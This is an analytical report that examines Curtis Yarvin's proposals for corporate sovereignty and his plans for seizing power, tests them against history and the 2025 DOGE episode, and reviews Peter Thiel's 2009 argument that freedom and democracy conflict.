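Yarvin's favourite argument for giving one person command is that it works for companies. He tells people to look around the room at everything a "monarchy" made, such as a laptop from Apple. He has said that a randomly chosen chief executive of a Fortune 500 company would run Washington much better than its current management. "Patchwork" argues that if firms run by committees, or by the votes of their workers or customers, did better, somebody would have founded one and beaten the rest.

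Some companies belong to their customers rather than to outside shareholders. Vanguard, one of the world's largest investment companies, belongs to the funds it manages, and so in effect to the people who invest in them. Many insurers and farm suppliers also belong to their customers. Shareholder-owned companies dominate large industry, but some of the most successful ones have weakened shareholders' power to remove the chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta with a small fraction of its shares, so the other shareholders can't remove him. Yarvin admires founders like Zuckerberg, but his design depends on owners who can dismiss the chief executive.

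Apple's history is mixed evidence for Yarvin's proposal. Its board sided against Steve Jobs in 1985 and pushed out three chief executives in a row between 1993 and 1997, by which time the company was close to bankruptcy. This supports Yarvin in that the board replaced failing leaders peacefully. But Apple's customers could buy another computer while the company struggled, and each dismissed executive left because he was legally required to.

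Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten, arguing that corporate governance only has to find competent managers because the rule of law is already in place, while a constitution has to produce the rule of law and defend it. The government would stop Apple's chief executive from keeping all the profits for himself, but if a president ordered the murder of the country's richest people, the police who should stop him would be working for him. Companies do well without separation of powers because they never face the problem it exists to solve. Alexander adds that Yarvin's early writing recognised this, which is why it included the board and the lock. Apple's success is therefore no evidence for the corporate state unless the lock works.

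Even with courts behind them, directors can lose a dispute with a chief executive. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. A lock on weapons wouldn't have helped that board, because it lost when the staff sided with Altman.

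Muzainy Shahiefisally, writing in Compact, argues that Yarvin has misread how companies work. A board elected by shareholders can dismiss the chief executive, so a state on this model would look a lot like a parliamentary democracy, where elected members can remove the prime minister. Shahiefisally also expects annual shareholder elections to produce even more gridlock than democracy does. This prediction is less convincing, since most company elections are uncontested and a sovereign company wouldn't have to follow Delaware law.

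Shahiefisally's point about ownership is better. Because shares are for sale, one rich buyer can acquire a majority. Changing a company's charter takes a majority in Delaware and 75 percent in Britain. In a country that worked this way, the buyer could rewrite everyone's rights. Yarvin told Finbarr that shares nobody could sell would turn into votes and produce something like the Venetian Republic, which a closed group of families ruled. But shares that anyone can buy could end up with just as few owners.

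Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital contracts, raised a related objection in the comments on Yarvin's blog. The official archive omits those comments at Yarvin's request, according to Unqualified Reservations' *Welcome to UR*, but a reader commenting at vincentl3, a Substack newsletter, recalls Szabo and others arguing that the rulers of a sovereign state would have totally different incentives from company managers. A manager who wants more money has to sell more or spend less, but a ruler can also take it by force. The reader says Yarvin never answered this properly and gradually stopped talking about government for profit. That left only an executive with absolute power, which is roughly what he later urged on Trump. The profit motive was supposed to give the executive a reason to treat people well, so dropping it removes much of the original argument.

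### What it costs if people can't leave

Residents have no vote, no court and no weapons, so their only protection is that the state loses money when they leave. The strength of that protection depends on how easily they can leave. Yarvin offers no calculation, so the following illustration is this report's own, using the standard pricing rule for a firm whose customers have some alternatives.

Suppose it costs the state *c* dollars a year to serve one resident, and it charges *t*. The elasticity, ε, measures how readily people leave, so that raising the charge by 1 percent drives away about ε percent of them. If ε stays constant, the number of residents is proportional to t^(−ε), and the profit is (t − c) times that number. A small increase in the charge brings in more from everyone who stays and loses the profit on everyone who goes. The gain and the loss balance when (t − c)/t = 1/ε, which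 gives, for any ε above 1:

t = cε/(ε − 1)

With *c* at $10,000, the most profitable charge is:

| How readily people leave (ε) | Yearly charge | Profit per resident | Profit as a share of the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $12,500 | $2,500 | 20% |
| 2 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| 1.25 | $50,000 | $40,000 | 80% |

Services, costs and the managers' skill are the same in every row. When ε is 1.25, raising the charge from $12,500 to $50,000 would drive out more than four-fifths of the residents and still nearly triple total profit. If ε is 1 or less, the formula has no solution, because every increase in the charge raises profit and the state would keep raising it until residents had nothing left to give. These figures only show the direction of the effect, since ε would change as the charge rose. A state could also take the same profit by letting the courts and streets decay without raising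 the charge.

A real state could charge more to people who would find it hard to leave, such as those with a local business, a sick parent nearby or only one language. Landowners would be in a particularly weak position because they can't take their land with them. If the state raises the property tax, buyers will pay less for the land, so an owner who sells and leaves still bears the loss.

Kling reached the same conclusion without the algebra. He wrote in 2009 that a Hilton hotel has some monopoly power over a guest, but that the guest's freedom to check out removes much of it. He thought government for profit works fine with "decent exit rights", but that without them he would have "what I have now". He deliberately left "decent" vague. He also relayed an objection from the economist Pete Leeson that a monopoly owner makes the most money by breaking his contracts and extorting his tenants.

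### Who guarantees the right to leave?

Yarvin says that if a state cancelled the right to leave, its residents would become slaves. He relies on the profit motive to prevent this, arguing that nobody would visit or move to such a place again and that the trapped residents would be sullen workers. He illustrates the loss in value by asking whether South Korea or North Korea is worth more today.

South Korea is worth far more than North Korea, but the Kim family has held on to the North since the 1940s. They can't sell the country, so they gain little from its potential value, and they would probably lose power if they opened the border. Yarvin's shareholders could sell, so they would have a better motive to raise the country's value. Still, a state that is already losing people has less of a reputation to protect. About three million people left East Germany before 1961, and its government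 responded with the Berlin Wall. A company in that position might calculate that a wall was cheaper than better government, and nobody could overrule it. Existing private cities mostly avoid this problem because they are inside a host country.

In a post at Econlib (2008), Kling compared a government run for profit to a slave-owner who feeds and educates his slaves to earn a higher return. A reader replied that educated slaves are more likely to rebel. The reader cited Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that owners encouraged drunkenness on holidays so that slaves would think they couldn't handle freedom. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. The owners wanted profit, but they also wanted to keep their slaves, so they were willing to give up some profit to keep them ignorant.

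Yarvin also promises exit only to a state that will accept the emigrant, and every state chooses whom to accept. Shahiefisally notes that freedom to emigrate means little if the most desirable states refuse immigrants. A state run for profit would admit a surgeon but might refuse the surgeon's disabled brother. The surgeon's situation would then be something like the first row of the table, while the brother's would be worse than the last row.

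The states might also stop competing with one another. Collusion among tens of thousands of them would be difficult, but mergers would make it easier. To block mergers, Yarvin wants each state to promise in its contract with residents that it will remain independently owned. He admits that a state could break this promise, though "usually not profitably". He also wants the shareholders to be anonymous, so nobody could tell whether the same investors owned all the neighbouring states.

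### Residents who bring in no profit

In "Patchwork" Yarvin asks what Friscorp should do with wards, his term for people who can't earn a living and whom no guardian or other state will take. He first suggests turning them into biodiesel for the city's buses. He then says he is kidding, and that the problem with the idea is that nobody would want to live in such a city. He says he wants "a humane alternative to genocide" that would remove these people from society without the moral stigma of killing them.

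The best alternative Yarvin can think of is to "virtualize" the wards. Each would live in permanent solitary confinement in a sealed cell, with a virtual-reality system that supplies "a rich, fulfilling life in a completely imaginary world." Wards might also do manual work by remote control. Yarvin expects no more than a few thousand wards in San Francisco, but says other regions contain large numbers of people who might be a pure loss to whoever owned the land. Once these people were virtualized, he says, villas could replace their shantytowns.

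He immediately calls this a drastic measure and unlikely to happen, because any person or charity could adopt a ward first. In the next instalment he says that a state which fed the poor into the vats would be unacceptable, and lists three safeguards:

- Cruelty would ruin the state's image and earn very little.
- Private charity would take care of people. Americans already put up with high taxes that they believe do good, so he thinks they would give plenty voluntarily.
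- The founders could give charities some of the shares. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, could swap its yearly budget of about $30 billion for shares that paid the same amount, and would no longer have to ask Congress for money.

The archive's home page warns readers against taking everything Yarvin wrote literally, and it would be wrong to report that he wants to turn poor people into fuel. The virtual-reality passage is harder to dismiss, since it comes after the joke and he goes on to discuss how the idea would scale. Whatever he meant by it, his own design creates the problem he is trying to solve, because a company gains nothing by looking after someone who costs more than they bring in. The shares for charities are the most useful of his safeguards because they would provide a steady income, but a charity would usually be a minority shareholder, and his state has no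 protections for minority shareholders.

Yarvin considers profit a poor substitute for conscience. Given the choice between financial and moral responsibility, he writes, "I will take the latter every time." He gives up on moral responsibility because he thinks no political structure can enforce it.

### Companies that ruled for profit

Yarvin says that there has never been anything quite like a sovereign joint-stock company and that the old chartered companies came closest. He mentions them only in passing, but the East India Company fits his design fairly well. Investors in London traded its shares and elected its directors, and very few of them lived under its rule. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect the land revenue of Bengal.

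Famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, estimated that it had killed at least a third of the population, though some historians think the number was lower. Hastings also reported that the Company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine. It did this partly through a levy called *najay*, which made surviving villagers pay the share of neighbours who had died or fled. The Company's dividend rose over the same years. Yarvin expects a state to treat people better when others leave, but the Company's collectors charged the remaining villagers more.

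The Company then ran short of money, and in 1773 it needed a loan from the British government. Misrule was bad for business, as Yarvin would predict, but the Company's financial trouble came too late to help the people who had starved. He could fairly add that Bengal's villagers had no rival state competing for them, and that shareholders who waited months for news from India couldn't supervise their managers. He also notes that chartered companies weren't sovereign, since they held their charters from a government. That point helps his case less, because Parliament restrained the Company by attaching conditions to the loan and passing a law to regulate its rule, and a sovereign corporation would have no parliament above it.

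King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. He claimed the forests and their wild rubber, and leased large areas to companies in which his state held shares. Soldiers and company guards made villagers gather rubber, took women hostage until the men delivered it, and killed or mutilated people in villages that fell short. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of the deaths from violence, hunger and disease vary widely, and some reach ten million.

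Yarvin argues that evil "just isn't that profitable" because the value of a state is the value of its real estate, and nobody wants to live next to atrocities. But King Leopold II's income from the Congo didn't depend on anyone wanting to live there. It came from rubber sold in Europe, and he spent much of it on grand buildings in Belgium. Yarvin's shareholders are supposed to replace single owners like Leopold, but the companies that leased his forests also had shareholders, and some paid very large dividends while the rubber lasted. Many villagers tried to flee into the forest or across the border into French territory, and soldiers went after them. Leopold gave up the colony after years of protest abroad. E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk who helped lead the campaign, had noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and returned carrying mostly guns and ammunition.

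## Yarvin's plans for taking power, and the test of 2025

Yarvin has given conflicting advice on how to replace the existing United States government with a sovereign corporation. In 2009 he told readers to renounce politics. In 2012 he called for dismissing the entire civil service, and by 2021 he wanted a popular leader to win an election and then take absolute power. From January 2025 Donald Trump's second administration tried parts of the later advice, so some of Yarvin's claims can now be checked against events.

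### Passivism

Yarvin set out his first plan in "A Gentle Introduction to Unqualified Reservations", a 2009 series. The plan had three steps: become worthy, accept power, and rule. Before starting, a follower had to master what Yarvin called passivism, which meant giving up every attempt to influence the government. *Taking Authority*, a sympathetic far-right essay by Laurel, quotes his list of what this "steel rule" forbade, which included suicide bombs, assassination, lawsuits, leaflets, campaign contributions, journalism and interning at nonprofits.

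Yarvin wanted people to accept a government over which they would have no power, so he thought his followers should first accept having no power over the present one. He also thought right-wing activism was mostly useless while universities and the press stayed hostile to it.

His other reason was Hitler, whom he called "the poster child for what happens if you break the steel rule." In passages that Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten, Yarvin describes Nazism as the old Prussian tradition of government corrupted by democratic politics. He cites a "Law of Sewage", by which one drop of sewage turns a barrel of wine into sewage. He argues that a movement that begins as a political party attracts people who enjoy power and feeds on their pleasure in "tearing hell out of the apes across the river." Passivism was supposed to keep those people away by offering them nothing. Yarvin wrote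 that he was often slightly relieved when right-wing populists lost.

His followers would build the "Antiversity" instead of a party. It would be a rival to the universities that was always right and kept quiet when it wasn't sure. He thought this would take about ten years. Laurel traces the idea to several websites Yarvin had proposed earlier. One, Revipedia, would start as a copy of Wikipedia. Rival factions would keep their own versions of disputed pages, and whatever they all agreed on could form a common page. Another, Resartus, would hold a kind of public trial on questions such as climate change and the Kennedy assassination.

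Once people trusted the Antiversity more than the government, it would design a replacement government, called Plan B. A candidate would then run for office promising only to hand power to the replacement. After winning, the candidate would revoke the Constitution, install the new charter and resign.

Something a little like this happened in Czechoslovakia. Václav Havel and other dissidents spent the 1970s and 1980s circulating banned writing and building independent institutions, and by the time the communist government collapsed in November 1989, many people trusted the dissidents more than the state. Havel became president before the end of the year. But Yarvin's rule would have forbidden most of what worked. Charter 77, the dissidents' founding document, was a petition to the government, huge crowds filled the squares in November 1989, and the new leaders held free elections the following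 June.

Yarvin didn't follow his own plan very closely either. Laurel points out that he skipped the instalment that would have described the Antiversity in detail and devoted most of a later one to mass propaganda and electioneering. He did say the Antiversity had to come first, but many of his readers went straight to the politics.

### RAGE and the elected king

In a 2012 talk, "How to Reboot the US Government", Yarvin proposed to "Retire All Government Employees", or RAGE, and said Americans would have to get over their "dictator phobia". In his account, civil servants can leak, delay and wait for the next election, so a president who removes only a few of them gains nothing that lasts. Yarvin therefore wanted to replace the whole organisation at once, as someone might wipe a computer and install a new operating system.

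Unlike the 2009 plan, RAGE could begin only once someone held the power to dismiss all government employees. Yarvin explained how to get that power in a lecture in a West Hollywood park in December 2021, which he published from memory in Gray Mirror as *Monarchism and fascism today*. He said that a leader with a mass movement behind him must "win the democracy game", then demand and take absolute power.

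Yarvin knew this sounded like fascism, and most of the lecture is about the difference. He defines a fascist regime as a monarchy that depends on a political movement. Because the regime needs its supporters, it favours them over everyone else, which creates a permanent civil war between members and non-members. A true monarch would use the movement to take power and then discard it. His supporters would "use their democratic power only once—to give it away." Afterwards the monarch would need nobody's approval and could treat all his subjects alike.

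Kings who didn't depend on a party have persecuted minorities anyway. Ferdinand and Isabella expelled the Jews from Spain in 1492, and in 1685 Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France. Yarvin's model of a ruler who ended politics is Augustus, who came to power in Rome after signing lists of citizens whom anyone could kill for a reward.

The plan in the lecture also depends on the leader's goodwill at its crucial step. Yarvin keeps a version of his board, now a group of anonymous trustees who could cancel the king's control of the weapons. But the first king appoints them himself, after he already has absolute power. A leader who didn't want supervisors could never appoint any, and the voters would have nothing left to bargain with.

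Yarvin's 2022 plan left even less room for this safeguard. Trump would hand the executive branch to a chief executive, who would govern without interference from Congress or the courts and answer only to Trump. In a January 2025 interview, quoted in part by a reader at Astral Codex Ten, Yarvin called Washington, Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt "basically national C.E.O.s". By about April, according to The Nerd Reich's *Curtis Yarvin Fears His Authoritarian Fantasy Is Flopping*, he was writing that the government should be "run top-down from the Oval Office".

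The three presidents used unusual power, but voters could have removed any of them. In August 1864, during the Civil War, Lincoln expected to lose the coming election and wrote a private note promising to cooperate with his successor. Lincoln was energetic, but a chief executive who could cancel the election would be a different kind of ruler.

### What Masters and Vance took from him

Two Republican Senate candidates spoke well of Yarvin's ideas in 2021. Both had long ties to Thiel, who paid for much of their campaigns. Blake Masters, Thiel's co-author, credited the RAGE acronym to a friend, and JD Vance named Yarvin on a podcast in September. The Nation and Prokop both treat the candidates as evidence that Yarvin's ideas had reached practical politics. Masters lost in Arizona in 2022. Vance won in Ohio that year and became vice president in January 2025.

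Vance praised Yarvin but took only part of what he offered. He thought it too pessimistic to wait for the existing order to collapse and save what could be saved. He preferred to seize the left's institutions and use them against the left. He advised Trump, if re-elected, to fire every mid-level bureaucrat, replace them with "our people", and defy the courts if they tried to stop him. In 2009 Yarvin had told his readers to leave the universities alone and build a better one, so Vance was rejecting the passivism that Yarvin had invented.

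Vance compared the policy he wanted to de-Baathification, an odd model. In May 2003 the American occupation authority in Iraq barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from public jobs and then disbanded the army. Ministries lost many of the people who knew how to run them, and some of the dismissed officers joined the insurgency. Iraq is probably the closest there has been to a full trial of RAGE. Yarvin could reply that the occupiers had no competent replacement ready, but that would mean the replacement matters more than the purge, and in 2009 he expected the replacement to take ten years.

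Yarvin plays down his connection to Vance. In July 2024, soon after Trump chose Vance as his running mate, Yarvin wrote that he had "barely even met" him and called him a "random normie politician", according to The Independent's *Commentator who reportedly influenced JD Vance’s politics calls Trump admin a ‘failure’*. He had a reason to say so then, since the association could have hurt Vance's campaign. But his statement is compatible with Vance's podcast comments, because a politician can borrow an argument from someone he hardly knows. They seem to have been friendlier by 2025, when The Nerd Reich described Vance teasing Yarvin affectionately.

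Yarvin, quoted in The Bulwark, says his ideas spread mostly through junior "staffers who swim in this very online soup." A DOGE adviser told The Washington Post in 2025 that it was an open secret that everyone in a policymaking role had read Yarvin. But having read him is a weak form of influence, and the adviser didn't cite a decision that would have gone differently without him.

### What DOGE did

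Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency by executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Despite its name, it wasn't a department. The order renamed an existing White House technology office, required agencies to set up small DOGE teams, and required agency heads to give DOGE access to their unclassified records and computer systems. It gave DOGE no power of its own to dismiss staff, cancel contracts or close agencies, but in practice many agency heads did what Musk's people asked. In February a White House official told a court that Musk was only an adviser and couldn't make government decisions. About two weeks later Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE.

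At a rally in October 2024, Musk said he could cut "at least $2 trillion" from the federal budget. In January he called that the best case and said he had a good shot at half of it. By April he was predicting $150 billion for the following year. The DOGE website eventually claimed $214 billion.

Journalists who checked the claims found far smaller savings. Early on, DOGE's website listed a saving of $8 billion on an immigration contract worth $8 million. In August 2025 Politico examined about $33 billion of claimed savings from cancelled contracts and could confirm roughly $1.4 billion. Much of the gap arose because many federal contracts have a ceiling, the most the government could ever spend under them, and DOGE counted the unspent part as savings even when nobody had planned to spend it. Politico also noted that the confirmed savings would go back to the agencies to spend unless Congress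 acted. Congress cancelled about $9 billion in spending in July 2025, most of it foreign aid.

Federal spending rose by about 4 percent in the financial year that ended in September 2025, to $7 trillion. DOGE started four months into that year and some payroll savings came later, so the increase doesn't fully measure its effect. But the original target was never realistic. Congress votes on only about $1.8 trillion of spending each year, including the whole military budget, and most of the rest pays for pensions, health care and interest on the debt. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of the government's civilian staff at $271 billion in 2022, so dismissing all of them would have saved less than a seventh of what Musk had promised.

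DOGE and the administration made much larger changes to the workforce. In late January the government offered employees about eight months' pay to resign. The email was titled "Fork in the Road", the title Musk had used for an email to Twitter's staff in 2022. About 75,000 people accepted. Agencies then dismissed thousands of recent hires, who had weaker legal protection. Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, later said that about 317,000 employees had left during 2025 and 68,000 had joined, a net loss of roughly one in ten employees. Most of those who left had resigned or retired.

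The administration cut the US Agency for International Development, which ran most American foreign aid, more than any other large agency. It cancelled over 80 percent of the agency's programmes within weeks and closed it as a separate agency on 1 July. A study in The Lancet projected that the cuts could lead to more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. The projection assumes that the cuts last and nobody else fills the gap, so the real number may be much lower. Even a small fraction of those deaths would be a serious harm, and the people affected have no vote in American elections.

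Courts slowed DOGE but didn't stop it. In March 2025 a federal judge in California ordered six departments to take back dismissed workers, and the Supreme Court paused the order in April. A judge in Maryland found that Musk had probably acted unconstitutionally in dismantling the aid agency, since he used the powers of a senior official without Senate confirmation. An appeals court suspended that ruling ten days later. In June the Supreme Court let DOGE see Social Security records, and in July it let the administration go ahead with planning mass layoffs. The California judge ruled in September that the dismissals of recent hires had been unlawful, but he didn't order the government to rehire anyone because too much had changed by then.

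Musk left at the end of May 2025 and within days publicly attacked Trump's tax and spending bill. In November Kupor told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, eight months before the executive order would have ended it. Musk said in December that DOGE had been "a little bit successful" and that he wouldn't do it again.

### How far DOGE followed RAGE

Some of Musk's reasoning was close to Yarvin's. In February 2025 Musk said that the government needed to delete entire agencies, comparing them to weeds that grow back if the roots are left in the ground. DOGE also sent in outsiders who reported to Musk instead of to the agencies, and moved quickly so that opponents wouldn't have time to organise. Kofman's *Curtis Yarvin’s Plot Against America*, the English original of the New Yorker profile, describes Yarvin's ideas as "surrealized in DOGE".

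But people could think of firing bureaucrats without Yarvin. Musk had already cut most of Twitter's staff after buying it in 2022. Vivek Ramaswamy, who was going to lead DOGE with Musk before he left to run for governor of Ohio, had promised during his 2023 presidential campaign to dismiss three-quarters of the federal workforce. In October 2020, near the end of his first term, Trump had signed an order making it easier to fire officials. Yarvin stated an old conservative wish in its most extreme form, and his version was popular with people who later worked in the government. This suggests he had less influence than either his admirers or his critics usually claim.

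DOGE also differed from RAGE in purpose. Musk promoted it as a way to save money, while Yarvin wanted to remove people who could obstruct the ruler. DOGE failed badly at saving money. It did better as a purge, but nine out of ten employees kept their jobs, and nobody had prepared replacements for those who left. The agency that maintains American nuclear weapons dismissed several hundred people in February and called most of them back within days. In March Trump reminded his cabinet that they, not Musk, were in charge of their own staff, and asked for a "scalpel" instead of a "hatchet", limits that a chief executive in Yarvin's sense would not have had to accept.

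So DOGE can't show whether RAGE would work, but it can test two of Yarvin's narrower claims. He had compared the power of elected Republicans to that of the Queen of England. That comparison looks wrong, because a British monarch could not have closed an agency that spent tens of billions of dollars a year or pushed out a tenth of the civil service. His early claim that a government which depends on popularity will lie about how well its policies are working held up better. The inflated savings on DOGE's website fit that prediction, although haste and a bad counting method explain some of the inflation.

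### Yarvin's verdicts

Yarvin was pessimistic about the second Trump term almost from the start. Kofman reports that two days after the 2024 election he told excited supporters to enjoy the feeling, because it wouldn't get any stronger. In a March 2025 post he graded the administration's first six weeks C-minus, The Bulwark notes. Other posts that spring, summarised in emptywheel's *Yarvin On Trump And His Henchmen*, criticised the seizure of non-citizens on the street and Trump's handling of tariffs. He told Kofman that the whole thing was a "vibes coup". In October he wrote that the revolution was failing and that he had to think realistically about how to flee the country, according to Boing Boing's *Trumpworld court philosopher Curtis Yarvin thinking about how to flee the country* (2025). He advised others in his position to make a "2029 plan".

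Yarvin gave his fullest verdict in late December 2025, in a post called "The Situation and the Solution". He called the administration "a tragedy" and said it had probably already lost. Mediaite's *Philosopher Who Influenced JD Vance Calls the Trump Administration a ‘Tragedy’* quotes his explanation at length. He argued that Trump had begun with "Rubicon energy", a reference to the river Julius Caesar crossed to start a civil war. Trump's supporters were excited because they thought real change was possible, but in Yarvin's view their excitement would last only as long as the offensive continued. When it stopped, he argued, the administration became part of the government it was supposed to replace. Yarvin thought Trump's flaw was that he "does not actually want full power." He expected Republicans to lose the midterm elections unless a sharp crisis revived them, and he expected Democrats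 to prosecute everyone involved once they regained the presidency.

Yarvin judged success by whether an action makes all future actions easier, according to Sellers's *In a New Post, Curtis Yarvin Thinks Trump Has Failed*, a hostile newsletter. Lower immigration and spending cuts didn't count, since the next president could reverse them. By that standard Yarvin may have been too gloomy, because the Supreme Court's orders of 2025 will make it easier for the next president who wants mass layoffs. Sellers instead concludes from the post that democracy is strong enough to absorb the pressure. That is partly right, but the courts often gave way and Congress mostly stood aside. The larger obstacles were that Congress had written most spending into law, that Trump's own cabinet wanted to keep its staff, and that Musk and Trump fell out.

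Republicans did lose in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. The loss was easy to predict because the president's party nearly always loses seats in midterm elections. Yarvin's explanation, that voters drifted away because the offensive stopped, is doubtful. In April 2025, while DOGE was at full speed, Musk campaigned in person for a conservative candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, and he and groups linked to him spent over $20 million on the race. The candidate lost by ten points in a state that Trump had won five months earlier. One state election can't prove much, but it suggests that many voters disliked the offensive itself.

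In December Yarvin proposed a "hard party", a disciplined organisation built to capture the state. Members would belong through an app, which would coordinate their votes and measure their loyalty. He accepted that Americans were not ready for real discipline, and said the energy would have to be engineered. In August 2026 he developed this theory in "A real path to grand politics". Petty politics, he wrote, is the politics of regular procedure, and grand politics is "the politics of the unlimited exception", in which anything can happen. He thinks only grand politics can save the country. The phrase recalls Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as the person who decides on the exception, and who joined the Nazi party in 1933.

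After the midterms, Yarvin wrote that Republicans had lost because they thought voters cared about issues. He called the United States "a Third World democracy in which parties are armies" and said Republicans should treat their voters as soldiers full of loathing and fear. He predicted that a Democratic victory in 2028 would probably create a permanent one-party state. Republicans therefore had one election left, he argued, and needed to use it to destroy the Democratic Party "as an effective historical force."

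Beauchamp (2026), in *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin*, argues that these posts have no content. Every election is a contest for power, so calling one a war adds nothing unless Yarvin says what makes American elections more warlike than Swedish ones. Beauchamp says Yarvin offers no evidence that radicals control the Democrats, who had just chosen the moderate Hakeem Jeffries as their candidate for Speaker by 251 votes to 11. He also finds it implausible that Trump's party had neglected loathing and fear, and he rejects Yarvin's claim that Congress is the "CEO" of the executive branch, since presidents have been gaining power for thirty years.

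Most of this is fair, and the lack of evidence is the most serious problem. Yarvin's remark about Congress isn't quite as silly as Beauchamp makes it sound, since Congress's control of the money is part of the reason DOGE saved so little. The comparison between parties and armies also has some substance. Yarvin had argued since 2007 that a party is a group of people allied to seize power, though back then he gave this as a reason to stay out of politics.

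### Did Yarvin abandon his safeguards?

Alexander made this charge in 2025, in the Astral Codex Ten essay "Moldbug Sold Out". He argues that the early Yarvin believed an autocracy would be worse than an ordinary democracy unless it met certain conditions, and that Trump's government met none of them. Yarvin now uses the reputation of his old design to reassure people about a government that lacks its safeguards. Alexander collects sixteen conditions from the early posts and scores the administration "zero out of sixteen". The conditions include:

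- the movement always tells the truth;
- it didn't begin as a democratic political party;
- it has a shadow government ready before it wins an election;
- it hands over to an apolitical administrator within a year;
- a board that represents shareholders can dismiss the executive;
- the regime doesn't try to shape public opinion.

The count of sixteen is a little unfair. Several conditions describe the same thing, since a joint-stock state, shareholder dividends and a shareholders' board all belong to one design. Another asks for a royal dynasty, which Yarvin had proposed to replace with shareholders, so no government could easily meet the whole list. One of them, that reactionary blogs attract no hostile attention, was probably a joke. But a shorter and fairer list would give the same result. Trump came to power through a party and mass rallies, he depends on his popularity with that party,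 and nobody like Yarvin's directors can remove him. (Congress can, by impeachment, but that is one of the checks Yarvin wants to abolish.)

Alexander considers the kinder explanation that Yarvin is acting as a good passivist, who is supposed to support whatever government exists. Yarvin once gave Joe Biden a joking endorsement on those grounds. But Alexander finds the support for Trump different in tone, and thinks it more likely that Yarvin despaired of the country and decided to gamble. In his essay, Alexander said he hadn't seen Yarvin explain where he changed his mind or why the old warnings no longer applied, and he invited Yarvin to correct him.

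The 2021 lecture comes closest to an explanation, although Yarvin gave it years before Alexander asked for one. In it he accepts that a mass movement is dangerous but says the danger passes if the leader discards the movement after winning. He also argues that classical fascism is no longer possible because modern people are too apathetic to march and fight. If this argument were right, the Hitler warning would matter much less than it did in 2009. But it depends on the leader discarding his own supporters, which Trump has shown no sign of doing. It also depends on people staying apathetic, and since December 2025 Yarvin has been looking for ways to end their apathy, first by engineering energy through an app and then by filling voters with loathing and fear.

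In the same lecture he said a one-party state is a permanent civil war between its members and everyone else. He now wants Republicans to win the next election so completely that the Democratic Party stops mattering.

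## Thiel's case that freedom and democracy conflict

Thiel objects to democracy because he thinks voters keep choosing less freedom, whereas Yarvin thinks it keeps people fighting over power. Thiel's best-known statement of this view is *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), a short essay in Cato Unbound, the online magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington. He had already criticised liberal politics on quite different grounds in 2007, and he has since added arguments about slow technical progress and company founders, not all of which are consistent with his earlier ones.

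### Why voters won't choose freedom

Thiel never defines freedom in the 2009 essay. He says he stands against "confiscatory taxes, totalitarian collectives" and the belief that everyone must die, but nearly all his evidence is economic, so in practice he measures freedom by how little the government taxes, spends and intervenes in markets.

Thiel presents the argument as a series of disappointments. As a Stanford student in the late 1980s, he started a newspaper to fight prevailing campus opinions. It helped undo some speech codes, but he decided that it had mostly reached people who already agreed with him. As a lawyer and trader in Manhattan in the 1990s, he concluded that capitalism "simply is not that popular with the crowd." He blamed the 2008 financial crisis on too much debt and on a government that protected people from their own risks, and he saw the government respond with more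 debt and more intervention.

Thiel thinks the trend is much older than that. He says the depression of 1920–21 was the last in the United States that didn't bring massive government intervention, and that a boom followed it. He calls the 1920s the last decade in which an American could be genuinely optimistic about politics. He argues that the vast increase in welfare recipients since 1920 and the extension of the vote to women, two groups he calls "notoriously tough for libertarians", have made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms.

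Thiel argues that freedom needs a small government, that most voters want a bigger one, and that arguing with them doesn't change their minds. He concludes that a government that obeys them will keep reducing freedom. Yarvin would conclude that someone other than the voters should rule, but Thiel looks for "an escape from politics in all its forms" and hopes technology will open places beyond the reach of politics.

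He considers three such places. On the internet, PayPal had set out to create a world currency beyond any government's control, and companies like Facebook were helping people form communities not bound by national borders. He admits that this escape "may be more imaginary than real." Outer space offers limitless room, but rockets had improved little since the 1960s, and he didn't expect free settlements there before the second half of this century. He thought the sea, where he was backing a project to build floating towns, was riskier than the internet but more realistic than space.

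Thiel rejects the idea that technology will bring freedom by itself. He describes a "deadly race between politics and technology" that might be very close, and says the outcome may depend on one person who builds "the machinery of freedom". Here the essay comes closest to the cult of the founder. In politics one person's choices count for little against millions of votes, but he thinks they may still be decisive in technology.

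PayPal's own history is not encouraging, because it became an ordinary payments company that checks its customers' identities and obeys financial regulators. Bitcoin, which launched three months before Thiel's essay appeared, came much closer to the original idea, though most people now buy it through exchanges that governments also regulate.

### The replies, and the remark about women

Thiel was one of several contributors to a debate that Cato Unbound collected as *About this Issue*. Patri Friedman, who ran the floating-towns project, wrote the lead essay and made a fuller case against elections than Thiel did. He cited surveys that put libertarians at no more than 16 percent of the population. He also argued that candidates raise money by promising favours, which puts those who refuse at a disadvantage from the start.

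Most readers outside the magazine noticed only the sentence about women. In Salon, Michael Lind accused Thiel of misogyny and suggested an island called Neverland "where girls aren't allowed to vote". Thiel replied within weeks that it would be absurd to suggest that anyone would take the vote from women, or that doing so would solve anything. He didn't think any class of people should lose the vote, he said, but he had "little hope that voting will make things better."

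The editor who had organised the issue defended Thiel on the Cato Institute's website. If a Democrat complained that white evangelicals vote the wrong way, he wrote, nobody would think the Democrat wanted to disenfranchise them. The comparison is partly fair, and nothing in Thiel's essay proposes taking away anyone's vote. But Thiel had named "the extension of the franchise to women" as a cause of the trouble, not just the way women vote, so readers had some reason to be alarmed. The editor also thought that Thiel could have chosen his words better and that libertarians should be persuading women instead.

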